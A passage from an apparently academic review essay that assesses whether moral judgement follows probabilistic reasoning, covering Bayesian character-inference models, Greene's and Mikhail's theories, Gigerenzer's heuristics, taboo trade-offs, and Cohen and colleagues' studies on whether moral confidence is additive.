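Siegel and colleagues write that the model explained the predictions in the first study with "87% accuracy". Yu and colleagues say that it captured 87 per cent of the *variance* in the laboratory and 76 per cent online. These claims differ, because someone guessing at random between two options would be right half the time but explain none of the variance. The figures also leave out everyone who hadn't learned the task, judged by whether their own predictions were worse than chance. This excluded one person of 39 in the laboratory, but 87 of the 253 recruits in the first online study.

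A good fit doesn't make these people ideal reasoners either. An ideal observer would have learned about both agents in the same way, and participants did not. The model fits them because it estimates, for each participant and each agent, how readily the impression changes. "Bayesian" here describes the form of the updating, in which surprise counts for more when uncertainty is high. Whether the uncertainty is reasonable in the first place is another matter. (Critics go further and say that a Bayesian model can fit almost anything.)

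More than one Bayesian model can also fit the same pattern. In *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation*, Story, Smith, Siegel and colleagues (2023) suppose that people sometimes sort others into "Good" and "Bad" and then blame circumstances for anything that doesn't fit. They attribute a liked person's rudeness to stress and a disliked person's kindness to an ulterior motive. This can follow from Bayes' rule, even though it looks like prejudice. Suppose that one person in ten is desperate. An honest person steals only when desperate, and then with probability 0.5, while a dishonest person steals with probability 0.5 either way. If the shopper is 90 per cent sure that the man is honest, seeing him steal should make her 53 per cent confident that he was desperate. If she is only 50 per cent sure of his honesty, applying the same rule to the same theft should make her 18 per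 cent confident.

Story and colleagues find that a hidden category of "Good" can account for the firmer impressions that healthy participants form of kind people. Siegel and colleagues attribute the same difference to the unsettling effect of bad people. Either mechanism could produce ratings that are firm for good agents and loose for bad ones. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2022), in *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, argue that people use different procedures to judge virtue and vice.

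None of these models requires a moral judgement to make predictions. A participant could learn that an agent will shock a stranger for 50p, and forecast his choices perfectly, without having an opinion about whether he should. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which participants judged harmful choices. Participants blamed the agent more when he caused more pain and less when he earned more money, and both effects were stronger if they already knew he was bad. So inferences about character affect verdicts on particular acts. But they don't determine how much blame a given amount of pain deserves, which is the question the "act the same way" model is meant to help answer.

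### Condemning one's own conduct

Suppose a man pads his expenses every month, thinks it dishonest, and sees a colleague padding hers for the same reasons. The paper offers its "act the same way" model as an account of how people judge *others*, so it covers his judgement of her but not of himself. He knows that he would act as she does, because he already does, so the model implies that his approval of her should be close to 1. But he may well think that she is as dishonest as he is.

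The model does better with a milder kind of hypocrisy, in which people judge others more harshly than themselves for the same act, because they know their own excuses but have to guess at a stranger's. Another explanation, from Yu and colleagues, is that people think profit partly excuses harm and care more about their own profits than about other people's. Yu and colleagues predict that generous people will be less hypocritical. Both explanations are about why people are lenient towards themselves, so neither accounts for the man who condemns himself.

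A defender might say that the man's condemnation is really regret, and that he wouldn't do it again. That fits someone who lost his temper once, but the man with the expenses expects to make another false taxi claim next month. The defender might instead say that "would" means what he would do at his best. But if "at his best" means "when behaving morally", he needs to know what is right before he can work out what he would do, which is much the same problem as with Lenman's improved self.

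The model also has trouble with admirable acts. Yu and colleagues mention Victoria Soto, a teacher who threw herself in front of her pupils when a gunman attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Many people who admire her doubt that they would have had the courage. They are unlikely to do what she did, but they are also unlikely to commit a theft they despise, so the probability alone can't distinguish the two acts.

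Experiments on moral dilemmas confirm that people can answer "would I do it?" and "is it acceptable?" differently. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports a gap between the two answers in the opposite direction from earlier studies. The researchers think this is because earlier studies asked what participants personally found acceptable, while theirs asked about a different kind of acceptability. People could still use the answer to one question as a rough guide to the other when they judge a stranger.

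There is some evidence for that connection. In research by Molly Crockett's group that Yu and colleagues describe, participants who were less willing to shock others for money gave more extreme judgements of blame, and cared more about the harm and less about the profit. The "act the same way" model predicts roughly this, but people's moral judgements could instead be shaping their choices. When other participants made such choices in a brain scanner, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex was highest for the options that people outside the scanner found most blameworthy. Crockett's group interprets this as evidence that moral norms make ill-gotten money less attractive, so that people's sense of what is blameworthy influences what they do. The shopper is sure that she would never steal formula to resell it. If she is sure because she thinks it would be wrong, her prediction of her own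 behaviour already depends on the moral judgement it is supposed to explain.

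## The view that rules, emotions and shortcuts decide

The shopper may have seen the tin go under the coat, felt a jolt of disapproval and thought "that's stealing" before she wondered why the man did it or what would follow. Several psychologists think much of moral judgement works like this. They accept that people can estimate probabilities, but think something else usually determines the verdict. People often reach moral verdicts in a second or two, and they rarely have the information they would need to weigh every outcome. They also sometimes regard the weighing itself as wrong.

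### Gut reactions

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower but can deal with unfamiliar problems. On this dual-process theory, the thought of shoving a man off a bridge provokes a strong emotional reaction, and most people follow it. The thought of pulling a switch provokes a much weaker reaction, so they count the lives instead. Greene also thinks people too often trust their gut reactions on modern problems those reactions can't handle.

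His theory allows that people in manual mode can multiply the number of lives by the probabilities. But if the automatic settings are inflexible, better odds should change the result of that calculation without weakening the emotional response. People's judgements should then follow the odds more closely when they have time to think than when they are rushed or distracted, and more closely in the switch case than in the push case.

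### Unconscious rules

The legal scholar John Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, thinks that people have to analyse an act before they can react to it emotionally. In his view, nobody can be alarmed by a push until they have worked out that one person is doing something to another, on purpose and without consent. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, acknowledge that this challenges theories that base moral judgement on emotion.

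Mikhail takes his model from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposes that people likewise have an innate moral grammar, and that two rules familiar to lawyers explain a large class of trolley verdicts. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented to it. The other is the principle of double effect, which can excuse a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend, provided the good effects outweigh the bad and there is no better option. A bystander who pulls the switch foresees a death but doesn't need it, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. A bystander who pushes the man uses his body to stop the trolley, so the principle doesn't excuse her.

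Greene supported his theory with brain scans showing that a set of "personal" dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. Mikhail, in *Any Animal Whatever*, replies that all 25 dilemmas describe well-known crimes or civil wrongs, and that 22 appear to describe what the law would call deliberate battery or murder. The scans therefore can't show whether the emotion produced the verdict or followed from recognising a crime.

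The rule against battery contains no probabilities, so a person who applies it strictly should refuse to push whatever the odds. Applying the principle of double effect can require them, because whether the good outweighs the bad can depend on how likely each is. Mikhail has also drawn on the lawyer Henry Terry's formula for reasonable risk. Its five variables include the chance that an act will do harm and the chance that it will achieve its purpose. So a person who judges by rules may still have to estimate probabilities to apply some of them.

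Greene's and Mikhail's theories both suggest that the odds should matter more for the switch than for the push. In Brand and Oaksford's first experiment, the odds mattered more for the push, though participants may not have believed the detail about the frayed wire.

### Moral shortcuts

In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that people mostly rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that use only some of the available information and aren't meant to find the best possible answer. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small worlds" and "large worlds". In a small world, such as a casino game or a trolley story, we know every option, consequence and probability, so we can calculate the best choice. Most moral decisions belong to the large world, where we don't know all of these and surprises happen.

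A shortcut can also give better results than a full calculation. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among funds. With 50 funds, an investor would need about 500 years of stock data before Markowitz's method did better than an equal split. With less data, errors in estimating the method's inputs outweigh its gains. Gigerenzer suggests that someone who guesses at the probabilities and values in a moral problem faces the same difficulty.

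Gigerenzer's main moral example is organ donation. About 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans sign up as donors. In France and Austria, where the law counts everyone as a donor unless they opt out, 99.9 per cent of people are potential donors. He thinks that most people in all these countries follow one shortcut: if there is a default, do nothing about it. The Dutch authorities sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million, with practically no effect. Someone who follows the shortcut probably won't respond to news that donated organs have become more likely to save lives, but will become a donor if the law makes donation the default.

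This is good evidence about what people do, but weaker evidence about what they judge to be right. In a survey, 69 per cent of Danes said they were willing to donate their organs, although only about 4 per cent were registered. The default seems to have kept many willing donors off the register without changing their minds about donation.

### Prices on sacred things

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied cases in which people object to the calculation itself. They define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so nobody may trade it against ordinary goods such as money. They call a proposal to do so a taboo trade-off.

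Tetlock and colleagues first recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked the libertarians, conservatives, liberals and Marxists among them about two kinds of purchase. Five were ordinary, such as buying a house, and nine were forbidden, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Only the libertarians showed little outrage at the forbidden purchases. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer against a plan to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had just read the list of purchases. The researchers call this moral cleansing, though they accept that the list may simply have made the threat seem more serious.

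In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. In the other he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly, and others that he agonised. Agonising reduced outrage when the choice was between two boys (3.18, against 4.37 for a quick decision), but increased it when the choice was between a boy and money (4.48, against 3.23). In the second case, participants thought worse of him for hesitating even if he went on to save Johnny.

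The participants faulted Robert for weighing costs and benefits carefully, which should trouble anyone who believes in doing so. But they may have been drawing a sensible inference about his character, because a man who takes a long time to choose between a child and new equipment probably thinks the two are close in value.

People also probably don't give a life infinite value. If they did, a one-in-a-million chance of saving Johnny would have the same infinite expected value as a near certainty, and they would have no reason to prefer the surer operation. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict what they say. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert might do better, for example, by pointing out that the equipment would save other children.

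### Statistics that people refuse to use

The same researchers studied "forbidden base rates". A base rate is how common something is in a group, and a Bayesian would normally start from it when judging a member of the group. In one experiment, 199 students read about an executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Each year, fire or break-ins damaged 10 per cent of houses in three towns and under 1 per cent in three others. Some participants also learned that the risky towns were 85 per cent Black.

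The researchers had used a questionnaire to sort participants into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives. Liberals who knew the racial mix rated "charge everyone the same" at 6.60 out of 9, compared with 4.94 for moderates who knew it. They were also more likely than the others to say that using the figures would be wrong even if accurate. They were no more likely to dispute the figures, so their objection doesn't seem to have come from doubting them.

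In another experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents and set the premium for a homeowner in a district where 1 house in 100 suffered fire damage each year. The company's table suggested $1,000 for that district and $100 for districts where the risk was 1 in 1,000. Some participants then learned that the risky district was 70 per cent Black and the safest one 10 per cent. Liberals cut their premium by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Of 52 liberals, 27 lowered the premium, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives.

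However, an agent can believe that the risk of fire is 0.01 and still think it unfair to make the residents pay for it. Someone who maximises expected value could do the same if she valued fairness. These participants restricted how an insurer may use a probability. Their answers would be stronger evidence against probabilistic reasoning if they had also lowered their estimates of the risk.

### Condemning an inference and making it

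Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, compared the judgements people condemn with those they make themselves. Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and you think there is a 0.7 probability that the man is the doctor. Suppose also that doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If you learn that the man performed surgery, your probability that he is the doctor should rise from 0.7 to 0.90. If you learn instead that the woman did, your probability that she is the doctor should rise from 0.3 to only 0.63.

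When Cao and colleagues asked 199 people about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, 93 per cent said that the two were equally likely to be doctors. The participants then read that "person X" thought the man was more likely to be one, and they rated this statement for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, giving it an average of 2.28 out of 7. In another study, participants with 30 cents to share gave X an average of 4 cents if he had said this and 10 cents if he had said that the chances were equal. But when X said the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, at least a third of participants agreed with him and the average ratings were close to neutral.

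Other participants each read about only one person and gave their own probabilities. Those who read that the man had performed surgery gave him an 86.4 per cent chance of being the doctor, and those who read that the woman had done so gave her 78.0 per cent. Cao and colleagues had also asked participants how likely doctors and nurses were to perform surgery. Applying Bayes' rule to each participant's answers gave averages of 87.7 per cent for the man and 72.2 per cent for the woman, close to what participants had said.

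In the final study, 348 people did both tasks. They thought a man who had spoken to air traffic control was more likely to be the pilot (89.7 per cent) than a woman who had done so (67.8 per cent). Then 79 per cent of them said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. Participants on average again criticised X, and even the harshest critics had judged the man more likely than the woman to be the pilot.

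Some of this criticism may be consistent. As many as two in five of the people who gave their own probabilities thought that nurses never perform surgery. If they are right, anyone who operates is certainly a doctor, and X is mistaken. This belief can't explain most of the responses in the final study, because 71 per cent of participants used the sex ratio in their own estimates and then ignored it when choosing which statement to agree with.

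Cao and colleagues suggest that the criticism might itself be Bayesian. Either a sexist or a statistician could have made X's remark. If participants think that sexists are ten times as common as statisticians, and that both are equally likely to say such a thing, they should think X ten times as likely to be a sexist as a statistician. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

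Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) objected to Bayesian explanations of this kind. They argued that modellers have too much freedom to choose the prior probabilities and other assumptions that make a model fit. Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint about Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. He argues that believers and atheists can both pick probabilities and values that justify what they already thought.

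Suppose a man refuses to push in the footbridge case. If the push has a probability p of working, it saves a net 5p − 1 lives on average. A modeller can explain the refusal by setting p at 0.1. She can also explain it by setting p at 0.7, so that pushing saves 2.5 lives, and adding a penalty of three lives for killing by hand. If the man had pushed, a penalty of two lives would have fitted just as well. We therefore can't tell from a single verdict whether he is calculating.

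Suppose a model explains a man's refusal to push someone in front of a trolley by adding a penalty of three lives to the one life lost. New cases can test this explanation. If p is the probability that pushing saves the five people on the track, he should push once 5p − 1 is more than 3, or p is above 0.8. With ten people on the track, the threshold falls to 0.4. If he still refuses when there are ten people and p is 0.9, the model has failed. The modeller could raise the penalty to nine lives, but if she has to raise it after every answer, she is only redescribing his answers. A plain rule against pushing would predict every refusal without adjustment.

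Another safeguard is to measure the probabilities separately. Cao and colleagues asked participants for their own priors, so their model could have failed badly, and it did miss the average for the woman who performed surgery by about six percentage points. Their account of why people dislike X lacks this safeguard, because nobody asked participants how common they think sexists are.

A different reply is that probability theory describes the task of moral judgement rather than the mental steps. It relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but by very different steps. Similarly, a gut reaction might give roughly the same answer as a calculation. But Mikhail (2017) claims that his moral grammar also describes the task, so it competes with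 the probabilistic account. The reply also concedes that even if we can *model* moral judgement as probabilistic reasoning, people may not reason that way.

Shortcuts might also approximate the calculation. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* sets out a model in which simple moral maxims approximate the weighing of consequences and give way in specific circumstances. "Don't push people off bridges" is a good maxim in this model because pushing someone off a bridge hardly ever saves anybody. Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology A Heuristic?*, similarly suggests that deontological thinking may be a shortcut that generally works well but sometimes leads to mistakes.

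Gigerenzer thinks it is a mistake to treat the calculation as the ideal. He cites the theory of the second best, a theorem from economics. According to this theorem, if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others need not bring us closer to it. That is a fair warning, but many approximations may still help. The success of equal shares also doesn't show that probability is the wrong tool for investors, because a Bayesian who doubted that she could tell good funds from bad ones would spread her money evenly too.

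### What would count against each side

If maxims approximate a calculation, we would expect people to abandon them when the calculation gives a sufficiently different answer. The probabilistic view would be hard to defend if people gave the same verdict whatever the odds and stakes, while believing the odds they were given and caring about the lives involved. It would also be hard to defend if probabilities and values measured in one set of cases predicted verdicts in new cases no better than a simple rule did. Verdicts that depend on the order in which cases are presented would also be some evidence against it.

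Greene's theory would be less plausible if rushed or distracted people followed the odds as closely as people with time to think. Mikhail's would be less plausible if better odds regularly led people to accept a battery that the principle of double effect doesn't excuse. Gigerenzer's account of organ donation would be less plausible if people ignored a change in the default but responded to a change in the chance that their organs would save someone.

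Researchers would need to look for these results in each person separately, because a group's average approval can rise smoothly with the odds even if half its members refuse to push whatever the odds.

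## Whether moral confidence obeys the laws of probability

Experiments that vary the odds or the motive show how people handle uncertainty about facts. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues instead tried to test people's confidence in moral claims, by checking whether it satisfies finite additivity. They knew of no earlier attempt, and psychologists had usually asked people to accept or reject a moral claim rather than say how sure they were of it.

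The test relies on the coffee-or-tea example, in which beliefs about the two drinks have to total 1 but desires for them can total more or less. Someone who loves both drinks may want each to degree 0.9, for a total of 1.8, while someone who would rather have water may want each to degree 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Over many such pairs, beliefs should total about 1, and desires should often total something else. A psychologist can then check whether moral judgements more closely resemble beliefs or desires.

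### Scoring the distance from 100

The first study checked that beliefs and desires differ in this way. It had 389 participants, mostly in their twenties, and 76 everyday choices, such as whether to take a big trip to India or South America. For some choices, participants rated how strongly they believed they would take an option, and for others, how much they would like to. They answered by moving an unnumbered slider, which started in the middle, between "Not at all" and "Very much". The researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100.

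Nobody rated both options of the same choice, so one person rated India and another rated South America. Someone who rated both could easily see that 70 for India implies 30 for South America, and might answer accordingly. With separate raters, the two ratings could tend to add up to 100 without the participants noticing.

For each choice, the researchers averaged the ratings of each option, added the two averages, and measured how far the total was from 100:

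distance = | average for A + average for B − 100 |.

If India averages 65 and South America 50, the total is 115 and the distance from 100 is 15. Because of the vertical bars, a total of 85 also gives a distance of 15. Without them, a choice that totalled 115 and another that totalled 85 would cancel out, and the two together would look perfectly additive.

Desires were significantly further from 100 than beliefs. At least four days later, participants also rated how significant each choice seemed to them, but these ratings made no difference. The researchers had assigned the choices to belief or desire at random, so the result is good evidence that the two attitudes differ.

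### Moral judgements fall in between

The second study, with 355 participants, added moral judgements. A separate group had picked out 20 dilemmas as requiring a moral judgement. In one, refugees from Africa want to enter your country, which can let them in or send them back. Participants in the moral group rated how appropriate they found one of the two options. Two other groups rated beliefs or desires about everyday choices from the first study that people had found highly significant.

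| Attitude | Average distance from 100 | Standard deviation | Answers around 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.04 | 6.14 | 8% |
| Moral judgement | 10.75 | 7.36 | 19% |
| Desire | 16.62 | 10.88 | 13% |

The three attitudes differed significantly overall (p = 0.002). Moral judgements were significantly closer to 100 than desires were, and did not differ significantly from beliefs. The moral group used the ends of the scale most, but the pattern stayed the same when the researchers left out answers near 0, 50 and 100.

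Failing to find a difference between moral judgements and beliefs doesn't show that they are equal, so Cohen and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis that could have supported equality. They would have treated two attitudes as practically the same if 95 per cent of the most plausible values for the difference lay within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, or roughly one point on the 100-point scale. For moral judgements and beliefs, only 27.7 per cent did, so the result was inconclusive. The difference between moral judgements and desires had a plausible range of 0.04 to 1.34 standard deviations, which only just excludes zero.

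The researchers also compared how well rival hypotheses predicted the data. The data favoured neither side on whether moral judgements match beliefs, but favoured a difference between moral judgements and desires. The researchers divided the first result by the second and report that the model in which moral judgements resemble beliefs predicted the data about 9.58 times better than the model in which they resemble desires. Most of that figure probably comes from the evidence against a match with desires. It doesn't mean the odds are nearly ten to one that moral confidence is additive.

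The published analysis may also make moral judgements look closer to beliefs than they are. It reports an effect size (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.26 for the difference between moral judgements and beliefs, and 1.08 for the difference between moral judgements and desires. The averages and standard deviations in the table give about 0.55 and 0.63 instead. The researchers' model gives less weight to unusual dilemmas, which may explain the discrepancy. By the averages alone, moral judgements are about two-fifths of the way from beliefs to desires.

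### Wanting what is right

If moral judgements are additive and people want what they think is right, then desires about moral matters should be additive too. Cohen and colleagues used this prediction to test their approach. The prediction assumes the desire-as-belief thesis, that a person desires something to the degree that she believes it is good. For example, if the shopper has credence 0.7 that it would be good for the guard to let the thief go, she wants him to do so to degree 0.7.

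The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 that a rational person cannot always satisfy this thesis. Let A be "the guard lets him go" and G be "it would be good if he did". Suppose the shopper gives each a credence of 0.5 and treats them as independent. On Lewis's theory of value, how much she wants A depends on how good things would be if A were true, so learning that A is true should not change how much she wants it.

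Suppose she learns only that A and G are not both false. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and G is true in two of them, so her credence in G rises to 2/3. If her desire for A matches her credence in G, it is also 2/3. If she then learns that A is true, her desire for A should stay at 2/3, but her credence in G falls back to 1/2, so the two no longer match. Cohen and colleagues accept that the thesis can have exceptions of this kind, and treat it as a claim about what people usually do.

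In their third study, the researchers split 717 people between belief, desire and moral judgement, but this time all three groups rated the same 21 moral dilemmas. Each person again rated only one side of each dilemma. The options that people found more appropriate on average were also the ones they wanted more on average. People's expectations about what would happen were not significantly correlated with either. As the researchers had predicted, desires were also significantly closer to additive than in the first two studies.

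These results fit the desire-as-belief thesis, but they fit other views about as well. The thesis requires the degree of desire to *equal* the credence, and a correlation shows only that the two tend to rise together. The researchers also describe a more general view, on which desire follows expected moral value. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that eating meat is permissible, with a value of 10, and that it is impermissible, with a value of −100. On this view, she should want to eat meat to degree 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. The desire-as-belief thesis is the special case in which the only values are 0 and 1. If someone's desires followed the general view, they would usually correlate with her credences too.

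In *Emotions and beliefs about morality can change one another*, Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (2019) had 20 students rate how strongly they believed various claims and how much they liked them. Each moral claim, such as "Some public and private schools should offer the same opportunities", had a factual counterpart, such as "Some public and private schools offer the same opportunities". Belief and liking were strongly correlated for the moral claims (0.82, where 1 is perfect) but not significantly for the factual ones (0.23). The correlation does not show which attitude influences the other.

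In a later experiment, 32 students recalled a pleasant event connected with a moral claim, and their average belief in the claim rose from 3.16 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. Recalling an unpleasant event lowered it from 3.03 to 2.86. When another 32 students thought of reasons to disbelieve a moral claim, they liked it less. The samples were small and the effects modest, and the memories may have changed belief by supplying evidence as well as feeling. Still, it seems likely that people's desires and moral beliefs partly shape each other.

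### The dilemma or the attitude

The third study makes the second harder to interpret, because it found that desires come closer to additive when they concern moral dilemmas. The second study used additivity to tell beliefs from desires, but its participants gave moral judgements only about moral dilemmas and desires only about everyday choices. The moral judgements may therefore have come closer to additive than the desires because of what the questions were about.

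This could happen because desires for opposite outcomes tend to compete. Someone who wants the refugees let in, for example, will usually want them not to be sent back. Desires to visit India and South America don't compete in this way, because a keen traveller can want both very much. Before a cup final, a football fan's desire for her team to win might have a strength of 95, and her desire for it to lose a strength of 5. These desires total 100, though they have nothing to do with belief or morality.

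Cohen and colleagues think that desires become additive in moral dilemmas because they follow moral judgements, which are already additive. Another possible explanation is that people see the options in most moral dilemmas as opposites, and that ratings of nearly any attitude towards opposites will total about 100. Asking about the cup final would help to separate the two explanations, as would asking about a moral dilemma with two attractive options, such as which of two excellent charities to support.

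The third study allows a better comparison than the second because all three groups judged the same dilemmas. If the totals for moral judgements were closer to 100 than those for desires, the choice of dilemmas could not explain the difference. The paper reports no comparison of additivity among these groups, but it does compare the desires in this study with those in the earlier ones. That comparison is slightly biased because the third study had about twice as many people rating desires as the second. Larger groups give steadier averages, which bring the total a little closer to 100 if the attitude is already nearly additive.

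### What the slider measured

A person can be certain that letting the refugees in is only slightly better than sending them back. She might set the slider to 60 when asked to what extent letting them in is appropriate, to mean that it is mildly appropriate. Someone else might choose 60 because he thinks the policy is clearly right if it is right at all, but isn't sure that it is. The question doesn't distinguish certitude from importance, and the whole argument depends on the answers measuring certitude.

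Cohen and colleagues do defend the wording against a different worry, that "appropriate" might refer to etiquette or law. Participants read the questions in Hebrew, and the Hebrew word has a moral sense that the English one lacks. This makes it more likely that they gave moral judgements, but it isn't evidence that they reported how sure they were.

A further problem is that the two moral claims don't exclude each other. A country cannot both let the refugees in and send them back, but it might be appropriate to do either, or appropriate to do neither. The laws of probability imply only that

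P(A is appropriate) + P(B is appropriate) = 1 + P(both are) − P(neither is).

The opposite of "it is appropriate to let them in" is "it is *not* appropriate to let them in", but the second group of participants did not rate that statement. Their ratings and the first group's therefore need not total 100. Someone with credence 0.3 that both options are appropriate and 0.1 that neither is should have a total of 1.2, or 120 points, which is 20 points from 100 but coherent. So the moral distance of 10.75 may include some reasonable departures from 100, and may also leave out some incoherence that happened to bring the total nearer to 100.

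Average ratings can total 100 even when individual participants' ratings would not. Suppose half the participants rate any option they see at 80 and the other half rate any option at 20. Each of two options will average 50, giving a total of 100, though one half would give totals of 160 and the other half totals of 40. Careless participants would also bring the total close to 100, because someone who moves the slider at random averages 50. The researchers removed the fastest 6.6 per cent of answers, which helps with carelessness but not with people whose totals would be too high or too low in ways that cancel out.

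Even if everyone were coherent, chance would keep the average distance above zero. The moral group had 117 people, or about 58 for each side of a dilemma. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30, which is a guess, chance alone would produce an average distance of more than 4. On that assumption, the score of 7.04 for beliefs is not far from the best we could expect.

### Why two options are the easy case

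People's factual beliefs are much more additive when they have two options to consider than when they have three or more. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and the same event can seem more or less likely when someone describes it differently. A person judges a description by comparing its support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, with the support for the alternative:

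P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A has a support of 6 and B a support of 4, she gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Her answers would add up to 1 for any other supports too, because the formula divides each support by the sum of both.

With three options, the probabilities usually don't add up to 1. Suppose a detective has three suspects, each with a support of 4, and she judges the first against "one of the others". *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes how packing alternatives together like this reduces the support that people see for them. If "one of the others" seems to have a support of 5 instead of 8, the first suspect's probability is 4/9, or 0.44. If she judges the other two in the same way, the three probabilities total 1.33.

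*The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (Windschitl, 2000) reports similar figures. Among students who gave percentages, the average sum across all possible answers was between 99 and 105 for stories with two answers, 115 or 126 for a story with three, depending on the version, and 132 for a story with four. People whose beliefs look probabilistic when there are two options therefore break the additivity law when there are three or four.

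Windschitl doubts that even the two-option totals reflect how people normally think. When people give a percentage, the scale reminds them that 70 for one side leaves 30 for the other. To avoid this reminder, he asked 372 students which of two statements they would bet five dollars on. Sally's description suggested both a politician and a journalist, while Pat's suggested neither a teacher nor a librarian. Each person had one of the two jobs. Half the students chose between "Sally is a politician" and "Pat is a teacher", and half between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian".

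A coherent student who prefers to bet on Sally in one pair should prefer Pat in the other, so about half of all the bets should go to Sally. Students who bet before giving any percentages placed 70 per cent of their bets on Sally, while those who gave percentages first placed 57.5 per cent on her. People often seem to consider the evidence for the statement in front of them and neglect the evidence for its rival, until a request for numbers makes them compare the two. Even when people do give numbers, their probabilities for the two options may not add up to exactly 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

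The slider without numbers was therefore a good choice, since it put less pressure on participants to make their answers add up. But if the results on Sally and Pat carry over, totals will depend on how strong the case is for each side of a dilemma, which is another reason to use the same dilemmas for every attitude.

A third option would make the test much more informative. Random answers would total about 150, so they would no longer look coherent. A third option would also separate the claim that moral confidence works like factual confidence from the claim that it obeys the laws of probability. If the first claim is true, moral confidence should break the additivity law with three options, by about as much as factual confidence does. The questionnaire for the third study included three moral dilemmas with three options each, but Cohen and colleagues did not analyse the answers in the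 paper.

### How much trouble this makes for non-cognitivists

Cohen and colleagues argue that their results require non-cognitivists to explain why certitude has a probabilistic structure and why desires follow it so closely in moral matters. They don't claim to have refuted non-cognitivism.

The first demand is a problem only for those who deny that moral certitude is a kind of belief, such as Makins, who takes it to be ambivalence. If moral certitude is an ordinary belief about how to classify an act, it should be additive anyway. For those who deny that it is a belief, the second study is some evidence that moral judgements combine less like ordinary desires than they would have hoped, but this evidence is weak as long as the dilemmas might explain the result.

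The researchers make the second demand of all non-cognitivists. They see no reason, for instance, why the strength of a person's wish to do something should match her confidence that it falls under some descriptive category. That is a fair challenge to the classification account, but the general finding that people want what they judge appropriate poses little problem for a view on which moral judgements resemble desires. If the slider measured the strength of people's approval, a non-cognitivist would have predicted the third study's correlation. She could also say that approval and desire were both nearly additive because the options were opposites. A cognitivist has to add that people generally want to do what they believe is right, which is plausible but isn't part of the view that moral judgements are beliefs. This second argument therefore seems to give cognitivism very little support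 until someone measures certitude separately from approval.

### A better test

The studies have had little follow-up. In March 2026, Scopus, a database of academic citations, listed four papers citing Cohen and colleagues, and no replication or published critique has been found.

A stronger study would start with moral claims that actually exclude one another. If an act has a moral status at all, it is required, permissible but not required, or wrong. Participants could say how sure they are of each claim in separate sessions, several days apart and among many other questions, so that the arithmetic isn't obvious. Researchers could then total each person's answers. In another session, they could ask how sure the person is that the act is permissible. If she gave 0.2 to "required" and 0.5 to "permissible but not required", she should now give 0.7. Researchers should also ask how bad the act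 would be if it were wrong, to separate importance from certitude.

The same participants would need to answer factual questions with three possible answers, and to say how much they wanted each outcome in the moral stories. If moral confidence works like factual confidence, the moral and factual totals should differ from 100 by similar amounts when the evidence is similarly balanced. Some stories should offer opposites and others two attractive options. If desires are close to additive only when the options are opposites, in moral and non-moral stories alike, the nature of the options explains the third study better than the desire-as-belief thesis does.

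The bets about Sally and Pat suggest a simpler test that needs no scale. One group would say whether they are surer that eating meat is wrong or that breaking a promise to a dead friend is wrong. Another group would say which of the two acts they are surer is *not* wrong. If 60 per cent of the first group choose meat, about 40 per cent of the second group should. In the bets, the corresponding figures for Sally were 61 and 80 per cent.

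## Whether people revise moral claims as they revise factual ones

The additivity tests apply to moral confidence at a single moment. Someone could pass them all on Monday and again on Friday, yet have changed her mind in between for no reason. Bayes' rule limits such changes by requiring that a piece of evidence multiply her odds on a claim by the evidence's Bayes factor. This factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

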